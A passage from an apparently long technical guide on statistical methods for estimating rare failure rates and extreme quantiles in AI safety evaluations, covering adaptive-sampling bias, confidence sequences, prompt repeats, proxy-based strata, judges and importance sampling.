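
The weighted estimate can be biased when the number of runs in a stratum depends on earlier outcomes. Suppose an evaluator tests a stratum with a failure rate of 0.001 using 200 runs, and adds 800 only if at least one of the first 200 fails. The observed failure rate over all runs then averages 0.000345, about a third of the true rate.

The bias arises because the extra runs correct overestimates but not underestimates. If the first 200 runs include a failure, the estimated rate is at least 0.005, and the next 800 runs pull it down toward the true rate. If they include none, the estimate is zero and stays there. In the running example, pooling all runs from the two-stage plan without protection gives an average estimate of about 0.00007, less than half of P.

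The limit theorem of Jourdain and Etoré implies that this bias eventually becomes negligible compared with the standard error, but it does not guarantee a small bias when a stratum has produced one failure or none. Carpentier and Munos point out that the usual variance formula, Σ w_h² σ_h²/n_h, in general does not give the variance of the estimate when the n_h depend on outcomes. The theorems about excess variance therefore apply to a substitute for the estimate's actual error.

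Ordinary confidence intervals can fail even without adaptive sampling. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean*, simulated two equal strata in which 99% of the values are slightly above 0.505 and 1% are zero, so that the mean is exactly 0.5. For some sample sizes, a standard t-test at the 5% level rejected the true hypothesis that the mean is at most 0.5 much more than 5% of the time. With 50 values from each stratum, 37% of samples contain no zeros. In those samples the observed spread is zero and the observed mean is above 0.5, so the data appear to be conclusive evidence that the true mean is above 0.5. Safety tests produce the same kind of data, with many passes and a few important failures.

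### A fresh second stage

The simplest way to avoid the bias is to use the pilot only to choose the split and to estimate P from new runs. Given the split, the new runs are independent of the pilot outcomes, so the weighted estimate is unbiased. Every stratum must receive some new runs, so the evaluator still needs a minimum share or another protection against a pilot without failures. Using 600 of 10,000 runs only for the pilot raises the relative error by only about 3% if the split is the same.

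The evaluator can also calculate one estimate from the pilot and one from the second stage, then average them with weights chosen before the test, such as 6% and 94%. Each estimate is unbiased, so the average is too. Pooling the raw counts gives a biased estimate, because the outcomes then influence how much weight each stage receives.

*Approximate Function Evaluation via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Baharav, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) extends the two-stage idea to evaluations whose total sample size is not known in advance. One application is estimating the weighted failure rate of a program with several classes of tests. The algorithm works in rounds of doubling size and reserves a minimum share for every class. After each round, it checks whether a final sample of that size would be accurate enough. If so, it draws a new sample and uses only that sample for the estimate. The evaluator chooses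 the accuracy and confidence beforehand, for example an error of at most 1% with 98% confidence.

In a simulation with 100 classes and very uneven failure rates, this algorithm was slightly more accurate than one based on upper confidence bounds. With a million samples, it was also more than 1,000 times faster to compute, because it assigns runs in batches.

Hait describes an unbiased estimate that needs no separate final stage. The evaluator picks the stratum for each run at random and records the probability π_h of choosing it. A failure in stratum h gets a score of w_h/π_h, a pass gets zero, and the estimate is the average score over all runs. The expected value of the next score is Σ π_h (w_h/π_h) p_h = P, whatever the current probabilities are. The evaluator can therefore adjust the probabilities based on earlier results, as long as none is zero.

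Choosing strata at random normally adds some variance, but very little when failures are rare. In the running example, the smallest possible variance is only 0.2% higher than under Neyman allocation. The danger is giving a stratum too small a probability of being chosen. If the evaluator lets the probability for everyday requests fall to 1%, a single everyday failure gets a weight of 90.

### Intervals that stay valid

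An evaluator who uses the results to decide when to stop sampling needs a confidence sequence. *Universal Inference* (2019) defines this as an infinite series of confidence intervals that are all valid simultaneously. With 95% confidence, the true value lies in every interval of the series, so the current interval is valid whenever the evaluator stops. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

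Spertus and colleagues construct such sequences for stratified samples, mainly for audits that compare paper ballots with machine counts. To test whether a stratum's failure rate could be as high as η_h, they imagine a gambler who starts with a fortune of 1 and bets before each run that it will pass, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly η_h. If the true rate is η_h or higher, the gambler makes no profit on average. A 1939 theorem of Ville then implies that the probability of the fortune ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

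With several strata, the gambler's fortune is the product of the fortunes in each stratum. The evaluator may use all earlier results to choose the next stratum, but not the outcome of the next run, so the choice cannot improve the odds. The evaluator can rule out an overall failure rate of η or more once the fortune has reached 20 for every combination of stratum failure rates that would give such a rate.

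Suppose the gambler always bets everything on a pass. After n_h clean runs in each stratum, the gambler's fortune is Π (1−η_h)^(−n_h), which reaches 20 exactly when the probability that all the runs are clean falls to 5%. The upper bound for tests without failures, 3 × max(w_h/n_h), is based on the same condition, so it remains valid even if the evaluator chose the strata in response to earlier results and stopped at will.

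A gambler who bets everything loses the whole fortune at the first failure, so in practice the gambler bets less. Under proportional allocation, always betting half the fortune gives a bound of about 6.0/n after n runs with no failures and 7.4/n with one. For 10,000 runs, these bounds are 0.0006 and 0.00074. A test with a fixed number of runs would give 0.0003 and 0.00047, so being able to stop at any time makes the bound about 1.6 to 2 times as large.

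Spertus and colleagues describe a simpler method, which calculates a bound for each stratum at a higher confidence level and adds up the weighted bounds. With three strata and 95% overall confidence, the fortune in each stratum must reach 59. In the combined test, three fortunes of 2.7 are enough, because their product is about 20. After 10,000 clean runs under proportional allocation, the simpler method gives a bound on P of about 0.0012, almost four times the combined test's bound. However, it also provides a bound for every stratum and works with any number of strata, whereas some versions of the combined test require too much computation for more than two or three strata.

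Adding up separate intervals also changes the best allocation. If each interval's width is proportional to σ_h/√n_h, the combined width is proportional to Σ w_h σ_h/√n_h, which Hait shows is smallest when n_h is proportional to (w_h σ_h)^(2/3). In the running example, hazardous requests would get 803 runs instead of 352. Hait warns that the formula does not suit strata with almost no variation, such as everyday requests here, and recommends finding the best split for them numerically.

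If the evaluator needs only P, not an estimate for each category, Hait recommends a single confidence sequence for the weighted scores w_h/π_h. In a simple case with J equally weighted strata, combining separate intervals for each stratum makes the interval for P at least √J times as wide, which is more than three times as wide for ten strata.

With either method that Spertus and colleagues describe, the interval stays wide when a stratum stops receiving runs. After the unprotected split of 200, 200 and 9,600 runs, the 200 everyday runs contain no failures, which is still compatible with an everyday failure rate of 1.5%. The upper bound on P is therefore at least 0.013, more than 80 times the true value, whereas the ordinary formula gave a relative error of 4%.

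## Proxy scores, prompts and repeated samples in language-model evaluation

The allocation rules so far assume that every run uses a new prompt. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an evaluator can also divide a stratum's runs between new prompts and repeats of old ones. Judging the answers often costs more than generating them, because a person has to read each one. Cheaper models can supply proxies, such as a smaller model's answers or an automatic judge's scores, which the evaluator can use to form strata, divide the labels among them or correct the estimate.

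### Prompts and repeats

Let q_i be the probability that prompt i fails on a single run. Within stratum h, these probabilities have mean p_h and variance σ_b², the between-prompt variance. The within-prompt variance, σ_w², is the average of q_i(1−q_i) and measures how much the outcome varies across repeated runs of the same prompt.

Suppose the evaluator draws m prompts at random from the stratum and runs each one r times. The observed failure rate of prompt i has mean q_i and variance q_i(1−q_i)/r. By the law of total variance, the observed rate of a randomly chosen prompt has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/r. Averaging over m independent prompts divides this by m:

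Var = (σ_b² + σ_w²/r)/m

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the same split. Adding repeats shrinks only the within-prompt term, while adding prompts shrinks both terms. The two variances add up to p_h(1−p_h), so with one run per prompt the formula becomes p_h(1−p_h)/m, as in the earlier sections.

If new prompts are free and plentiful, one run per prompt is best. When m prompts are run r times each and the total n_h = mr is fixed, the variance of the estimated failure rate is (rσ_b² + σ_w²)/n_h, where σ_b² is the variance in failure rate between prompts and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. This increases with r unless all prompts fail equally often. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) expresses the loss of precision using ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. Running one prompt r times gives as much precision as r/(1 + (r−1)ρ)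 runs on different prompts.

In the running example, hazardous requests fail at a rate of 0.05. Suppose a tenth of them fail half the time and the rest never fail. Then the variance between prompts, σ_b², is 0.0225, the variance within prompts, σ_w², is 0.025, and the between-prompt share of the total, ρ, is 0.47. With 350 different prompts run once each, the estimated hazardous rate has a relative error of 23%. With 50 prompts run seven times each, the relative error is 46%, and unlimited repeats of those 50 prompts would only reduce it to 42%.

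The evaluator can estimate ρ by repeating only the prompts that fail. If s is the probability that a prompt fails again after failing once, then ρ = (s − p_h)/(1 − p_h). In this example, s is 0.5. If every hazardous prompt failed 5% of the time, s would be 0.05 and ρ would be zero, so a repeat would be as informative as a new prompt.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompt templates and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median ρ was 0.74, so unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues warn that this result depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They used a low value of 0.3 for most models.

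Harmful answers can behave differently from programming errors. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Many prompts therefore have a small but nonzero q_i. Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to provoke failures. Rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, a variation that repeatedly sampling one wording would miss.

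### When new prompts cost money

A new prompt can be expensive if an expert has to write it or check its reference answer. Let c_p be the cost of a new prompt and c_r the cost of a run, including the judging of its output. A budget of B pays for m = B/(c_p + r c_r) prompts, so the variance is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/r)(c_p + r c_r)/B

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best number of runs per prompt:

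r* = √(σ_w² c_p/(σ_b² c_r))

If prompts are free, r* is zero, so the evaluator runs each prompt once, which is the minimum. For the hazardous requests above, if a new prompt costs nine times as much as a run, r* is 3.2. Three runs per prompt then give a variance 22% lower than one run per prompt for the same money.

On the programming problems, Zhou, Wen and colleagues calculate that five runs per problem are best only when a new problem costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run. They also find that the interval widens little when the number of runs is somewhat off the optimum. If problems cost ten times less than the evaluator assumed, using five runs widens it by only 9%.

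This result also changes the split between strata. When r* is at least 1 in every stratum, the best share of the money for each stratum is proportional to

w_h (σ_b √c_p + σ_w √c_r)

where the variances and costs are those of stratum h. A stratum in which prompts differ widely should get more money if its prompts are expensive, and the evaluator should spend much of it on new prompts.

### A fixed set of prompts

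Sometimes the evaluator wants the average failure rate on a particular list of M prompts, such as a published benchmark. If the evaluator runs m of them r times each, for a total of n runs, the variance is very nearly

σ_b² (1/m − 1/M) + σ_w²/n

The first term becomes zero once every prompt on the list has been run at least once. Until then, the evaluator should keep adding prompts. After that, only repeated runs can reduce the error, and enough of them can make it as small as desired.

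Suppose the 50 hazardous prompts above are the whole list, and that five of them fail in half of their runs and the rest never fail. Seven runs of each prompt then estimate the list's failure rate with a relative error of 17%, compared with 46% for the failure rate of all hazardous requests. An evaluator who treated the 350 runs as independent would report 23%, which is too high for the list and too low for all hazardous requests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that treating all runs in their data as independent made the intervals about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed list and about half as wide as they should be for new problems.

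Using the same prompts for several models also makes comparisons between them more precise. When the same prompts are hard for all the models, part of the variation between prompts cancels out in the difference between their scores. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), each of four models answered the same 200 prompts eight times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* uses repeats to look for failures that a first round missed.

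### Strata from a smaller model's answers

An evaluator can use a smaller model to guess which questions a larger one will find difficult. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, do this in four steps:

1. The smaller model answers every question ten times. The evaluator groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the semantic entropy, −Σ f log f, where f is the share of the answers in each group. It is zero when all ten answers agree.
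2. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum. The evaluator sorts the others by entropy and divides them into four strata of equal size.
3. Each stratum receives labels in proportion to N_h(√(a_h(1−a_h)) + 0.75), where N_h is its number of questions and a_h is the average share of the ten answers that fall in the largest group.
4. The evaluator labels the larger model's answers to a random sample from each stratum and calculates the weighted estimate.

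The estimate is unbiased even if the smaller model is poor, because that model affects only the strata and how the samples are divided among them. Liu, Liu and colleagues first tried choosing questions one by one according to the smaller model's uncertainty and reweighting them. This did no better than simple random sampling, because a question on which the smaller model was wrongly confident received a very large weight.

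The tests used models from the Qwen and GPT-5.4 families on four benchmarks with known answers: MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro, which cover many academic subjects; GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions; and MMBench, which combines images and text. Each result averages 3,000 simulated samples. With 70 labels, the method's mean squared error was up to 28% lower than that of simple random sampling. To reach the same error, the method needed 144 labels instead of 200 on MMLU-Redux, 266 instead of 340 on MMLU-Pro, 22 instead of 30 on GPQA-Diamond, and 68 instead of 80 on MMBench, an average reduction of 22.9%.

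On MMLU-Redux, they also compared several ways to split the labels among the same five strata. The following figures are averages over budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

| Split of the labels | Mean squared error, as a share of that under simple random sampling |
|---|---|
| Proportional to stratum size | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional to the square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
| Neyman, using the smaller model | 83.7% |
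| Neyman, using the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The small differences in this table are uncertain, because with 3,000 simulated samples, chance typically changes a mean squared error by 2% to 3%. For example, with 100 labels, the split based on the smaller model scored 80.7% and the split based on the true standard deviations scored 85.7%, although the second split is the theoretical optimum apart from rounding.

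The offset of 0.75 keeps this method close to proportional allocation. A pass-or-fail outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the term in brackets always lies between 0.75 and 1.25. The most heavily sampled stratum therefore gets at most 1.67 times as many labels per question as the least sampled one. When errors are common, this is often enough. If a model gets 4% of the questions wrong in one stratum and 50% in another of equal size, a ratio of 1.67 achieves about four fifths of the possible gain over proportional allocation.

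Errors are common on these benchmarks, and the same offset would be far too large for rare failures. In the running example, even using the true standard deviations instead of the smaller model's guesses, the rule allocates 8,964 runs to everyday requests, 1,023 to sensitive advice and 13 to hazardous requests. The relative error is 75%, compared with 79% for proportional allocation and 39% for Neyman allocation. An offset of 0.003, close to the standard deviation of everyday requests, would reduce the relative error to 41%.

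Removing the offset is also risky. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) examines which outputs to label when deciding whether to adopt a new version of a model. If the evaluator applies Neyman allocation to an automatic judge's scores, prompts on which the judge is certain receive no labels, even though the judge may be wrong about them. Mixing in uniform sampling solves this, but an equal mix can need nearly twice as many draws as the best design.

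### Gains from sampling and from estimation

Automatic scores can improve both the choice of outputs to label and the calculation of the final estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured these gains separately on three datasets of human preferences between answers and a fourth in which people had judged whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. Every item already had a human label, so they could hide the labels, simulate an evaluation and compare the estimate with the true value. Their main tests used a quarter of the labels.

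Most of the gain came from sorting the items into ten strata by score and sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. Without these strata, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. Shuffling the scores at random eliminated the gain.

They then used the scores to correct the estimate. If the sampled items in a stratum have a higher average score than the whole stratum, the correction lowers the average of their human labels by an amount that depends on a coefficient. After stratification, even the best possible coefficients reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. Without score strata, the correction reduced it by about 5% to 38% on the preference data. Stratification and correction therefore use much of the same information, so their separate gains cannot simply be added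 together.

Unequal allocation had larger effects in both directions. Applying Neyman's rule with standard deviations estimated from the scores reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, and the changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores were close to 1 in the highest stratum, so the rule cut its labels from 25 to 5. But people had accepted only 77% of the answers in that stratum, and its actual standard deviation was 0.42. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests, mostly by moving the allocation closer to proportional.

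A pilot did not reliably correct these mistakes. With pilot and later labels pooled, for all 19 systems a split learned from at least a fifth of the labels had a higher error than one based on scores alone. Averaging the two splits did better than the score-based split for 17 of the 19 systems, but for only one of eight preference tests. The nominal 95% confidence intervals for the 19 systems then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

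The score-based split had lower error for most systems, but with 250 labels per system it identified the best one in 97.2% of simulations, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within five to ten score strata and using the human labels without a correction.

This advice does not transfer directly to rare failures. In the running example, proportional sampling within strata reduces the variance by only 1.6%. The gain would be large only if a score put most failures in strata where a large share of outputs fail.

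### Automatic judges and rare failures

A biased judge can still be useful for forming strata. In a test of AI agent safety, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that a language-model judge gave an average risk rate of about 65.5%, while experts gave 52.5%. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' verdicts. The judge's bias does not affect the estimate if the evaluator uses the verdicts only to sort outputs into strata, but it does if the evaluator calculates the failure rate from them.

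*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many verdicts from a judge. It jointly estimates the failure rate, the judge's true-positive rate (the share of failures it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless outputs it flags). The human labels also set limits on the judge's two rates, which makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased. On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating the rates separately in strata defined by the judge's confidence increased the reduction to about 30%.

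They also prove that an error in the false-positive rate matters most when failures are rare. If a judge flags 90% of the failures in the running example and 0.1% of the harmless outputs, about seven in eight flagged outputs are false alarms. If the evaluator believes the false-positive rate is 0.09%, the corrected estimate of P is 70% too high. Measuring the rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 human labels on harmless outputs. Two-phase screening with human labels from both groups avoids this problem.

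### Importance sampling of outputs

Besides oversampling a stratum of prompts, an evaluator can apply importance sampling to the outputs, drawing answers from a modified version of the model that fails more often. The evaluator weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one, and counts each pass as zero. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate, as long as the modified model can produce every failing answer that the original can.

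For a prompt with failure probability q, the variance of a single weighted run is

q(u − q)

where u is the average weight of the failing answers, taken over the failures that the original model would produce. In plain sampling every weight is 1, and the variance is q(1−q). If the modified model makes every failing answer 20 times as likely, u is 0.05. For small q, the variance is then about 20 times lower.

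Angell and colleagues report that their weighted estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from plain sampling. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside evaluators often lack.

Importance sampling of outputs reduces only the variance within prompts. With one run on each of n_h random prompts, the variance for the stratum is

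(σ_b² + v_h)/n_h

where v_h is the average of q_i(u_i − q_i) over the prompts. Neyman allocation therefore gives the stratum runs in proportion to w_h √(σ_b² + v_h). If the method reduces the standard deviation by the same factor in every stratum, the shares stay the same. Otherwise, strata where it works well need a smaller share.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example uses the modified model only for sensitive advice, with weights of 0.05. If every sensitive prompt fails with probability 0.001, the stratum's Neyman share falls from 5,053 to 1,845 of the 10,000 runs, and the relative error of P falls from 39% to 24%. Suppose instead that 0.2% of the sensitive prompts fail half of the time and the rest never fail. Even a modified model that removed all the variance within prompts would leave the stratum with 4,192 runs and P with a relative error of 33%. If a weighted run costs more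 than an ordinary one, the evaluator should divide the share by the square root of the cost.

The weights can also make the estimate unreliable if the modified model seldom produces some of the original model's failures, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes. These failures have huge weights, so the variance is high even when the modified model fails often. A test will usually miss them and give an estimate that is too low, much as a plan with only 100 everyday runs does.

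*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits the weights by mixing the altered distribution with the original one. If a tenth of the samples come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10. The paper applies importance sampling to inputs from benchmarks where models rarely fail and the failures are concentrated. It aims to sample each input in proportion to its frequency times its probability of failure. This is optimal if the model either always or never fails on each input. If the model fails on some inputs only sometimes, the square-root rule applies to them.

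Two newer methods also reduce the number of runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes failures more common, measures how their rate changes and extrapolates back to the original model. It estimated probabilities down to about 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labeled runs, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference values. Liu, Didier and colleagues keep the original model but generate more continuations from partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure and fewer from the other answers.

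### Comparing estimates of rare failures

A factor of three is a large error, and whether an overestimate or an underestimate is worse depends on how people will use the estimate. They may miss a danger if it is too low, or waste effort on false alarms if it is too high. The allocation rules minimize mean squared error, which penalizes an estimate ten times too high 100 times as much as one ten times too low.

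Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose an adjustable penalty. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, a case some other measures do not allow. The exponent α sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates. With ε close to zero, α = 0 gives half the squared error, and α = 1.5 gives equal penalties to overestimates and underestimates by the same factor. At α = 2, the measure penalizes an estimate ten times too low almost five times as much as one ten times too high. For any α, reporting the true probability gives the lowest penalty.

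The study compared four methods on language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than those in commercial use. Each method estimated how often random inputs would make a particular word or word fragment the model's most likely next output. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion random samples for each type of input, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Two methods based on importance sampling of inputs often returned zero for the rarest cases. A third method tended to overestimate, while the study's own method was less biased but gave more scattered estimates.

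The choice of penalty changed how the methods ranked. With the balanced penalty, the proposed method was best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the method that tended to overestimate did better. Evaluators should decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before comparing methods. Those who mainly fear missing a danger may prefer a method with a higher mean squared error if it seldom reports a rate far too low.

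## Allocation for an extreme quantile

A failure rate measures how often the severity score passes a fixed threshold. An evaluator can instead fix the frequency and estimate the threshold. The extreme quantile y_t is the score that outputs exceed with a given small probability t, such as 1 in 10,000. If a chatbot answers a million requests a day, about 100 of those answers will score above that quantile. Banks use quantiles to decide how much capital they need to cover large losses, and nuclear engineers use them in safety assessments, as Dong and Nakayama describe in *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo*.

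The evaluator first estimates the tail probability at every score, then finds the score at which it equals t. In stratum h, S_h(y) is the probability that the severity score exceeds y. The tail probability for all requests is the weighted sum

S(y) = Σ w_h S_h(y)

and the quantile solves S(y_t) = t. In practice, each run in stratum h carries a weight of w_h/n_h. The evaluator sorts the scores of all runs from highest to lowest and adds up the weights until the total first exceeds t. The score at that point is the estimate, ŷ_t.

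### Variance and the best split

For a fixed score y, the estimated tail probability Ŝ(y) is a weighted failure rate, where a failure is a score above y. Its variance is therefore Σ w_h² S_h(y)(1−S_h(y))/n_h.

The next step converts an error in probability into an error in score. Near y_t, the tail probability falls by about f(y_t) per unit of score, where f is the probability density of the scores of all real outputs. If Ŝ is too high by a small amount δ, it crosses t at a score that is too high by about δ/f(y_t). This gives

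ŷ_t − y_t ≈ (Ŝ(y_t) − t)/f(y_t)

an approximation that Dong and Nakayama credit to Bahadur. The variance of the estimated quantile is then approximately

Var(ŷ_t) ≈ (1/f(y_t)²) Σ w_h² S_h(y_t)(1−S_h(y_t))/n_h

The density depends on the real outputs and not on how the evaluator divides the runs. The best split therefore minimizes the sum, and Neyman's rule does this when each stratum receives runs in proportion to

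w_h √(S_h(y_t)(1−S_h(y_t)))

The evaluator can choose the split without knowing the density, but needs it to calculate a standard error from this formula. Densities are hard to estimate where there are few scores. The evaluator can instead find the two scores at which Ŝ(y), plus or minus two of its standard errors, equals t. If enough runs score above the quantile, these two scores form an approximate 95% interval for it.

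The formula also assumes that scores vary continuously. If a judge grades severity from 1 to 5, the quantile is always one of the five grades, so it can stay the same even if the failure rate doubles. With such a scale, an evaluator learns more by estimating the share of outputs above each grade.

Whether a quantile is easier to estimate than its tail probability depends on how heavy the tail is. With a million plain random runs, an estimated probability of 1 in 100,000 has a relative error of 32%. Nakayama and Tuffin (2024), in *Some Asymptotic Regimes for Quantile Estimation*, calculate relative errors for the matching quantile. For a million runs, these are 2.7% if the scores follow an exponential distribution and 16% if they follow a Pareto distribution with shape 2, which has a much heavier tail. In a heavy tail, the score has to rise a lot to lower the probability noticeably, so a small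 error in the probability becomes a large error in the score.

### Two strata with different tails

The running example records only passes and failures. A second invented example has severity scores and two strata. The common stratum has weight 0.99 and tail probability e^(−y). The rare stratum has weight 0.01 and tail probability (1+y)^(−2), the Pareto shape above.

An output from the rare stratum is more likely than one from the common stratum to exceed any given score above about 2.5. An evaluator who looked only at typical outputs would have no reason to oversample the rare stratum, because both strata have an average score of 1 and the median is lower in the rare stratum (0.41) than in the common one (0.69).

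| Target | Quantile | Share of outputs above it that come from the rare stratum | Best share of runs for the rare stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.06 | 15% | 4.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.57 | 75% | 14.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30.62 | almost 100% | 99.9% |

For the 1-in-10,000 quantile, the tail probabilities are 0.0000256 in the common stratum and 0.00747 in the rare one. The corresponding standard deviations are 0.00506 and 0.0861, and multiplying by the weights gives 0.00501 and 0.00086. The rare stratum therefore gets 0.00086/0.00587, or 14.7%, of the runs. This is much less than its three-quarters share of the outputs above the quantile because the rule uses the square root of the tail probability.

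The share then rises to 36% for the 1-in-20,000 quantile and 99.9% for the 1-in-100,000 quantile. At a score of 30.62, the common stratum's tail probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so that stratum needs almost no runs.

The evaluator has to combine the strata's probabilities before finding the overall quantile, because it is not a weighted average of the strata's own quantiles. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, the quantile is 11.5 in the common stratum and 315 in the rare one. Their weighted average is 14.6, less than half the correct value.

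No single split suits every quantile. The following table shows the variance of each estimated quantile as a multiple of the smallest possible variance, using the large-sample formula.

| Split | Rare stratum's share | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1% | 1.10 | 2.9 | 100 |
| Best for 1 in 1,000 | 4.1% | 1 | 1.3 | 24 |
| Best for 1 in 10,000 | 14.7% | 1.09 | 1 | 6.8 |
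| Equal | 50% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Best for 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1 |

The split for the most extreme quantile leaves only seven of 10,000 runs for the common stratum, so the less extreme quantiles are almost impossible to estimate. With two strata, equal allocation gives at most twice the variance of the optimal split, whatever the tails look like. It is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who wants to report several quantiles or does not know which stratum has the heavier tail.

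### The mean and the average beyond the quantile

Neyman's rule for the average score uses the standard deviation of the scores in each stratum. In the example, the rare stratum's standard deviation is infinite, so the rule gives no usable allocation. This problem doesn't arise for the quantile, because the variance of its estimate depends only on whether each score exceeds y_t.

If the score cannot go above 100, the rare stratum's standard deviation is about 2.5, and the best share of samples to give it for estimating the mean is 2.5%. With this split, the variance of the estimate of the 1-in-100,000 quantile is about 40 times the minimum.

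A quantile marks where the worst outputs begin, but two systems with the same quantile can differ greatly in how bad those outputs are. An evaluator may therefore want the average score of the worst fraction t of outputs. Finance calls this the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. It equals

y_t + (1/t) Σ w_h E[(Y_h − y_t)₊]

where Y_h is a random score in stratum h and (Y_h − y_t)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds the quantile, or zero if it does not. Raising the y_t in this formula slightly increases the first term and reduces the second by the same amount. A small error in the quantile therefore hardly matters, and the best split is proportional to w_h times the standard deviation of the excess. With scores capped at 100, the rare stratum should get 30% of the runs for the average of the worst 1 in 1,000 outputs, compared with 4% for the quantile at the same level.

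*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends this rule to processes with several steps, such as a language model that repeatedly reviews its own answer. The paper measures returns, for which low values are bad, and proves that the split chosen to estimate the mean can be worse than the best split by a factor equal to the number of categories.

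In one example, ten categories are equally common. Nine of them return 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, while the tenth returns 0 a tenth of the time and 5/9 otherwise. All ten have the same mean and variance, so the split for estimating the mean gives each the same number of runs. But only the tenth produces returns below 1/3, the cutoff for the worst 10%, and the average of that worst 10% depends on how often it does so. Giving the tenth category nearly all the runs makes the variance of the estimate of that average ten times smaller than an equal split does.

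Bourigault and colleagues prove that the mean and the tail average have the same best split when imperfect results are rarer than t. For example, if only 2% of runs fall short of a perfect result, the worst 10% consist of all these runs and some perfect ones, so the tail average changes in proportion to the mean.

Their experiments show that the split can be hard to learn. In a test with ten categories, of which only one mattered, a split learned from a pilot had 16% to 22% of the mean squared error of equal allocation, even counting the pilot's samples. When all ten mattered equally, the learned split had 4.3 to 5.4 times the error of equal allocation.

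Bourigault and colleagues also tested workflows in which a language model answers a multiple-choice question and then reviews the answer in further calls. The evaluator could restart the review from any combination of answer and confidence, which gave 91 categories per question. With six calls, the learned split did worse than equal allocation for two of the six models because pilots had missed rare but important outcomes. Averaging the learned split with one based on how often the workflow reaches each category cut the error to 6–9% of the error under equal allocation. These tests drew from stored answer distributions, so they could calculate the true values and repeat each evaluation many times.

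They suggest comparing the pilot's splits for the tail average and for the mean. If switching between them would move at least 21% of the runs, the evaluator uses the tail split, and otherwise the mean split. The evaluator then averages the chosen split with the visit-based one. This rule chose the better design, or an equally good one, in 141 of 148 settings.

### Strata from a cheap model

An evaluator without ready-made categories can form strata from a fast model's predictions. *Controlled Stratification for Quantile Estimation* (Cannamela, Garnier and Iooss, 2008) describes such a method for computer simulations that take many minutes per run. The fast model predicts the result for a large number of random inputs, and the quantiles of these predictions set the boundaries of the strata. If a stratum runs from the 85th to the 95th percentile of the predictions, its weight is exactly 0.10.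 The analyst then runs the full simulation on randomly chosen inputs from each stratum.

The simplest version uses a fixed split. To estimate the 95th percentile, Cannamela and colleagues divided the predictions at the 50th, 90th and 95th percentiles and gave each of the four strata a quarter of the runs, so half of the runs went to the top tenth of the predictions.

If the simplified model is unrelated to the full one, Cannamela and colleagues calculate that this split roughly doubles the variance of the estimated tail probability compared with plain random sampling. The exact factor is Σ w_h²/a_h, where a_h is each stratum's share of the runs. It is 1.66 for these strata and approaches 2 for more extreme quantiles. If the simplified model is very accurate near the quantile, the variance falls to a tenth or less of that under plain sampling, so the possible gain is much larger than the possible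 loss.

A second version learns the split in two stages:

1. Run a pilot with a split chosen in advance, and estimate the quantile from it.
2. In each stratum, calculate the share of pilot runs above the estimated quantile.
3. Apply Neyman's rule to these shares to decide how many runs each stratum should have in total.
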